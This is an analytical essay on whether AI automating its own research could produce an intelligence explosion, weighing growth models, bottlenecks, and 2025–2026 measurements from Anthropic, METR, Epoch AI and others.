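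Several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% in software and 0.4% in hardware, and a 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.7% in hardware and 0.4% in software. Either loop alone fades, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both fields improve by 1%, each improves by another 1.1% in the next round, then by 1.21%, and so on.

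In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out, however, that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult and how much they will hold back the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise leaves to future work the task of estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

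Hardware improvements also take longer to put to use. A company can start using a better program almost at once, but new chips need factories and data centres that take years to build. Ord has shown that a strict singularity is impossible if every round of improvement takes some fixed minimum time, so these delays would also have to shrink towards zero. The six-year figure is better evidence that the loops could reinforce each other than that growth would become infinite in six years.

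### How many researchers can work at once

The growth equation allows progress at any speed if enough researchers work on it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. Extra people help only if someone can divide the work into separate tasks and combine the results.

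A parameter such as λ doesn't capture this limit. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Trammell proposes that only a limited amount of research effort can be useful at any given moment, and that "parallelization technology" raises the limit. For example, a precise simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating AI agents lets more of them work on one project.

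Whether an explosion happens then also depends on how fast this maximum rises. Suppose that every doubling of software quality doubles the number of automated researchers but raises the number who can work usefully by a smaller factor, 2^p. With the values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues' main calculation, progress still accelerates if p is above 0.72, though more slowly than if p were 1. If p is 0.72, each doubling raises the number who can work usefully by about 65% and growth is exponential. If p is lower, the growth rate falls over time.

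Nobody has measured p. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when they start to duplicate each other's work, then repeating the test with better coordination tools. He expects a large one-time gain when machines replace people, because copies share results easily. The machines could also become faster, develop better judgment or differ more from one another, without adding more researchers. His argument therefore weakens the case for an explosion driven by more researchers more than the case for one driven by more capable researchers.

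### The length of training runs

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies fixed computing power and months-long training as the two major obstacles to a software explosion, but describes plausible ways around both. Chan and colleagues write that developers can get around long training times by further training an existing model instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability sooner.

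The second option involves a trade-off between model quality and training time. Suppose a training run takes three months and each generation of software makes training four times as efficient. A developer could use the whole gain to build a better model and still wait three months, or use it all to save time and get a model of the same quality in about three weeks. The developer could also split the gain by halving the length of the run and doubling the effective compute. Runs would then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, for a total of less than six months however many generations there were.

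In theory, this satisfies Ord's requirement that the rounds shrink fast enough. It also requires researchers to find each fourfold improvement in half the time the last one took, and training to have no minimum duration. But each update to a model during training has to wait for the one before, so part of the process stays serial however many chips a developer has. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much workarounds can help.

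### A century in a decade

Outside AI research, more of the work happens in laboratories, hospitals and factories, where feedback is slower. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that these delays will slow progress but not prevent a very large acceleration. They think the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, starting soon after AI systems match human researchers. Fixed delays of a few years would only postpone that decade. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, which could happen without progress continuing to accelerate.

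They start from the growth of "cognitive labour", the thinking that people and machines contribute to research. They estimate that the AI part grows at least 25-fold a year and the human part 4%. They say the AI part therefore grows 600 times faster, based on yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. Measured in doublings per year, the ratio is about 82, which is still very large.

They then use the growth equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, values based on the US economy. In this model, technology currently improves by about 1.25% a year. For it to improve ten times as fast, research effort would have to rise 21.5-fold immediately and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times its current level after ten years. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in that time, enough for more than 300 years of progress if research needed only thinking.

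To allow for physical work and equipment, they give cognitive labour a weight of 70% and assume σ is 1. If physical work and equipment don't grow, the required increase in cognitive labour rises to roughly 7,000-fold, which is within the 10,000-fold they allow. In their scenario, cognitive labour would still far exceed what is needed.

But that conclusion depends on σ. If thinking and physical work are complements, no amount of thinking can push research effort past a ceiling. The table shows how many years of progress, at the present pace, would occur in a decade if unlimited cognitive labour were available from the first day. It uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's other values.

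| Physical labour and equipment | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 years | 83 years |
| 10 times as much from the start | 55 years | 138 years |
| 100 times as much from the start | 106 years | 195 years |

At σ = 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would not produce a century's progress unless the laboratories expanded too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention Trammell's related objection that extra researchers might add to progress only logarithmically. A ten-million-fold increase in researchers would then raise annual progress from 1.5% to 19.6%, slightly more than tenfold. However, the equation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once that is included.

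### Trials, simulations and factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that physical limits don't hold back every field equally. Mathematics, computer science and parts of biology could advance far enough to make up for slow progress elsewhere. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments, and replace some experiments with simulations. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output.

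AlphaFold is a good example of computation replacing laboratory work, but it was trained on protein structures that laboratories had already measured. It doesn't fully explain what a protein does or why it folds the way it does. Simulations work best where earlier experiments have made them reliable, so they may be least useful for the most unfamiliar questions.

Averaging progress across fields also makes the prediction easier to fulfil. A decade with centuries of progress in mathematics and almost none in medicine might count as a century on average, but patients would notice little of it. Liang points out that even if an agent designed a perfect drug in seconds, clinical trials would still take years. Suppose each round of trials lasts five years and the next drug depends on its results. Twenty successive rounds would fit in a century, but only two in a decade. Running more trials in parallel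 would test more drugs, but it wouldn't fit more successive rounds into the decade.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Liang nevertheless considers this consistent with the novelty bottleneck, arguing that the work would take years instead of months because it requires successive insights. Better measurements early in a trial might shorten each round of testing considerably, but a treatment meant to prevent disease over decades would still be hard to test quickly.

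Manufacturing could also expand. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to build factories that make more robots. If a factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of factories do so, the number of factories doubles about every 2.5 years. In another of their examples, a $100,000 robot costs $25,000 a year to run and replaces five full-time workers who each earn $50,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in less than six months, so reinvested earnings could double the number of robots twice a year.

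The second estimate assumes that robots become skilful enough to replace these workers and that the work keeps its value as more robots compete to do it. The two estimates lead to very different results. With unlimited cognitive labour and σ at 0.5, the equation gives about 42 years of progress in a decade if physical labour and equipment double every 2.5 years, and about 260 years if they double every six months.

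## Measured acceleration in AI development

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Some measure how much of the work AI does, some measure how much faster people work with it, and a few provide evidence on whether progress is speeding up. A high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for another. If AI writes all of a company's code but the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, their projects won't finish much sooner. And if AI doubles the pace of research once, progress will be faster from then on, but it won't keep accelerating.

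### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic thinks the 80% figure is an underestimate, because its records miss some of Claude's code and other programs generated some of the remaining lines.

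Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure who is running the research, which counting lines of code does not show. It uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

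Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It relies on Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The jump to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were already near the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement could have pushed them over it at about the same time.

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the "clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models." The figures are good evidence that people at Anthropic now delegate more work to Claude, but they do not measure the speed of development.

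Other companies have published less. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google as saying much the same about work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, but neither gives a share. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI had reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell how much of the compute internal coding now uses.

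### How much faster people work

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

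The nonprofit METR found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, and that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge the benefit. This is a good reason to be cautious about the self-reported gains in METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, which were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

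Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic saved four years of labour only if it would otherwise have assigned someone to the job, and it cites such long-deferred work as an example of what people now use Claude for.

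Anthropic's staff study of October 2026 suggests why research doesn't speed up as much as coding. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents' total working hours passed those of Anthropic's employees in March. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the study, points out that these hours measure time spent computing and using tools, whether or not the result was useful.

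The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. At that rate, an agent in a ten-hour session works for two hours and waits for eight. Making the agent ten times as fast would shorten the session to 8.2 hours, while immediate human replies would shorten it to two. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the person as the serial part. The waiting may delay work less than it seems, since one person can direct several agents and answer them in turn, but that person's attention is still limited. In some teams, reading everything that Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half of the working week. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

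### Whether progress is speeding up

To see whether AI is improving faster, researchers need a measure that stays comparable over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 40 tests into one score (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later update, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024.

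Progress therefore became faster in 2024 and has been roughly steady since. The speedup came almost a year before Claude Code, when Claude wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so the feedback loop is unlikely to have caused it. A steady rise on this index still means exponential growth in what goes into the models. The score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.72-fold, so a rise of 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold yearly increase in compute with no improvement in software.

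The task length measured by METR has also grown faster since 2024, doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Anthropic cites this as a sign that improvement is accelerating, but its own examples don't show doubling times that keep shrinking. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Task length therefore grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. In January 2026, METR revised its estimate for Sonnet 3.7 to 60 minutes, which makes the two increases almost equal, at 15-fold and 12-fold.

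Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the length of tasks Opus 4.6 completes half of the time was slightly above the trend, while the length it completes 80% of the time was on the trend or slightly below it. For the next model, Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the 50% length was at least 16 hours. The longest task in METR's test takes a person 30 hours, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, there are too few failures to show at what length its success rate would fall to half.

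Todd estimates from Mythos's results on other tests that its true figure might be about 40 hours. If Mythos came two months after Opus 4.6, a figure of 16 hours means that task length was doubling every 4.8 months, which is no acceleration, while a figure of 40 hours means that it was doubling every five weeks.

Longer tasks wouldn't completely settle the matter, because the length of the tasks a model can complete could rise sharply while its underlying ability improved steadily, as in Ord's example of the time between a machine's mistakes. Todd mentions that many people expect task length to grow faster, since a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to work for several months.

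Mythos also did unusually well on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses whether this jump was the start of a faster trend. The jump could be temporary if Mythos was just a larger model that used more compute than usual, and it could be partly an illusion if Anthropic works harder on the tests in its own index. The writer Ramez Naam converted the score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive jump, although his chart seems to contain an error for at least one older model. Naam argued for broader scepticism in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models have improved much more on public tests than on the research that would drive AI self-improvement.

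### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration came later in the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining the company's training data, compute and unpublished test results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's index, its models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. Growth in compute didn't explain the change. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain.

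On that estimate, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. This is consistent with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document published with the model, in which Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

METR's result doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch's steady trend. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so one developer can speed up without changing it much. But Anthropic's index may exaggerate the improvement, because it tests tasks whose results are easy to check. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors.

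The study also shows that individual employees can speed up much more than their company's overall progress does. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even if they were right, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

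### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company whose progress has doubled in speed may still depend on hiring more people and buying more chips every year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. For software efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, the condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

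- The return to research, r.
- The response of research effort to more capable models.
- The response of the models' capability to more efficient software.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. To estimate how much efficiency improves capabilities, they use Epoch's index and assume that better software has the same effect as more compute, so a 2.72-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points. They have almost no direct evidence on how much each point increases research effort, so they calculate the threshold it would have to reach, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

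Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If a 4.5-point improvement in models doubles the research effort, the next doubling of efficiency takes no longer than the last. If it raises effort by less, progress slows unless people add more researchers or compute.

To estimate the actual response, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI had no effect on productivity then and that it now makes researchers four times as productive, as in Anthropic's survey. On these assumptions, each point has added about 9% to productivity, well below the threshold. The table applies the same calculation to other speed-ups, including the lowest and highest figures from METR's survey of technical workers.

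| Speed-up over 16 points | Extra effort from each doubling of efficiency | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 10% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 22% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 48% | 0.56 |
| 11.7 times | 100% | 1 |

Even 0.56 is probably an overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that speeding people up raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research also depends on compute.

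But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the response has probably risen. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. They therefore conclude that the loop appears to be strengthening but isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which they don't rule out in the near future. Chan and colleagues likewise write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

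The conclusion also depends on how fast software is improving. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to 1.18, so a fourfold speed-up would be enough. But this estimate is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year to the index, and training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year, would add another nine or ten. The best models have gained only 14 to 16 points a year. With threefold growth in efficiency, the total would be 16 to 18, which is much closer.

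A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. If its strength is 0.5, an improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Progress that depends on a steady supply of new people and compute would eventually settle at twice its former pace. METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. While the pace was still rising, nobody could distinguish this progress from the start of an explosion by its speed alone.

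### Where machines are already ahead

Machines surpassed people at routine calculation, and probably at predicting text, without producing a noticeable feedback loop. At Anthropic, code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

Models now also exceed people at some parts of research. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original program is, so it doesn't mean that real training runs could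 go 52 times as fast.

A superhuman result on one part of a process may add little to the whole. If one step accounts for half the cost of training and AI makes it 52 times as efficient, while the other half stays the same, training as a whole becomes only 1.96 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts", which end when the improved part no longer accounts for much of the cost. They also think AI might accelerate in areas where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, well before it does elsewhere.

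In a less narrow test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

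The ability to choose what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave models the work up to that point and prompted them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. But in 127 other cases where the researcher's choice had been good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Models seem to be useful for catching people's mistakes, but they don't seem to have better judgement overall. They also still fail at some practical work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can do in hours or days.

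### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the numbers can't represent the whole field.

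Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic tried to measure something similar with its researchers' detours.

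Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants suggested several reasons for the difference. People at the companies had watched earlier objections fail and regularly discussed these scenarios at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot. But believers are also more likely to join AI companies, and the companies have an incentive to exaggerate their progress to investors. Company researchers may therefore both know more about the latest systems and be more biased towards optimism.

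The interviews took place before most of the changes at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds. Several had named the length of tasks AI can complete as a sign to watch. At the time, they described systems that could handle software tasks of one or two hours, and one participant thought reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. METR's test can't show whether later models have reached 40 hours, because its longest task takes 30.
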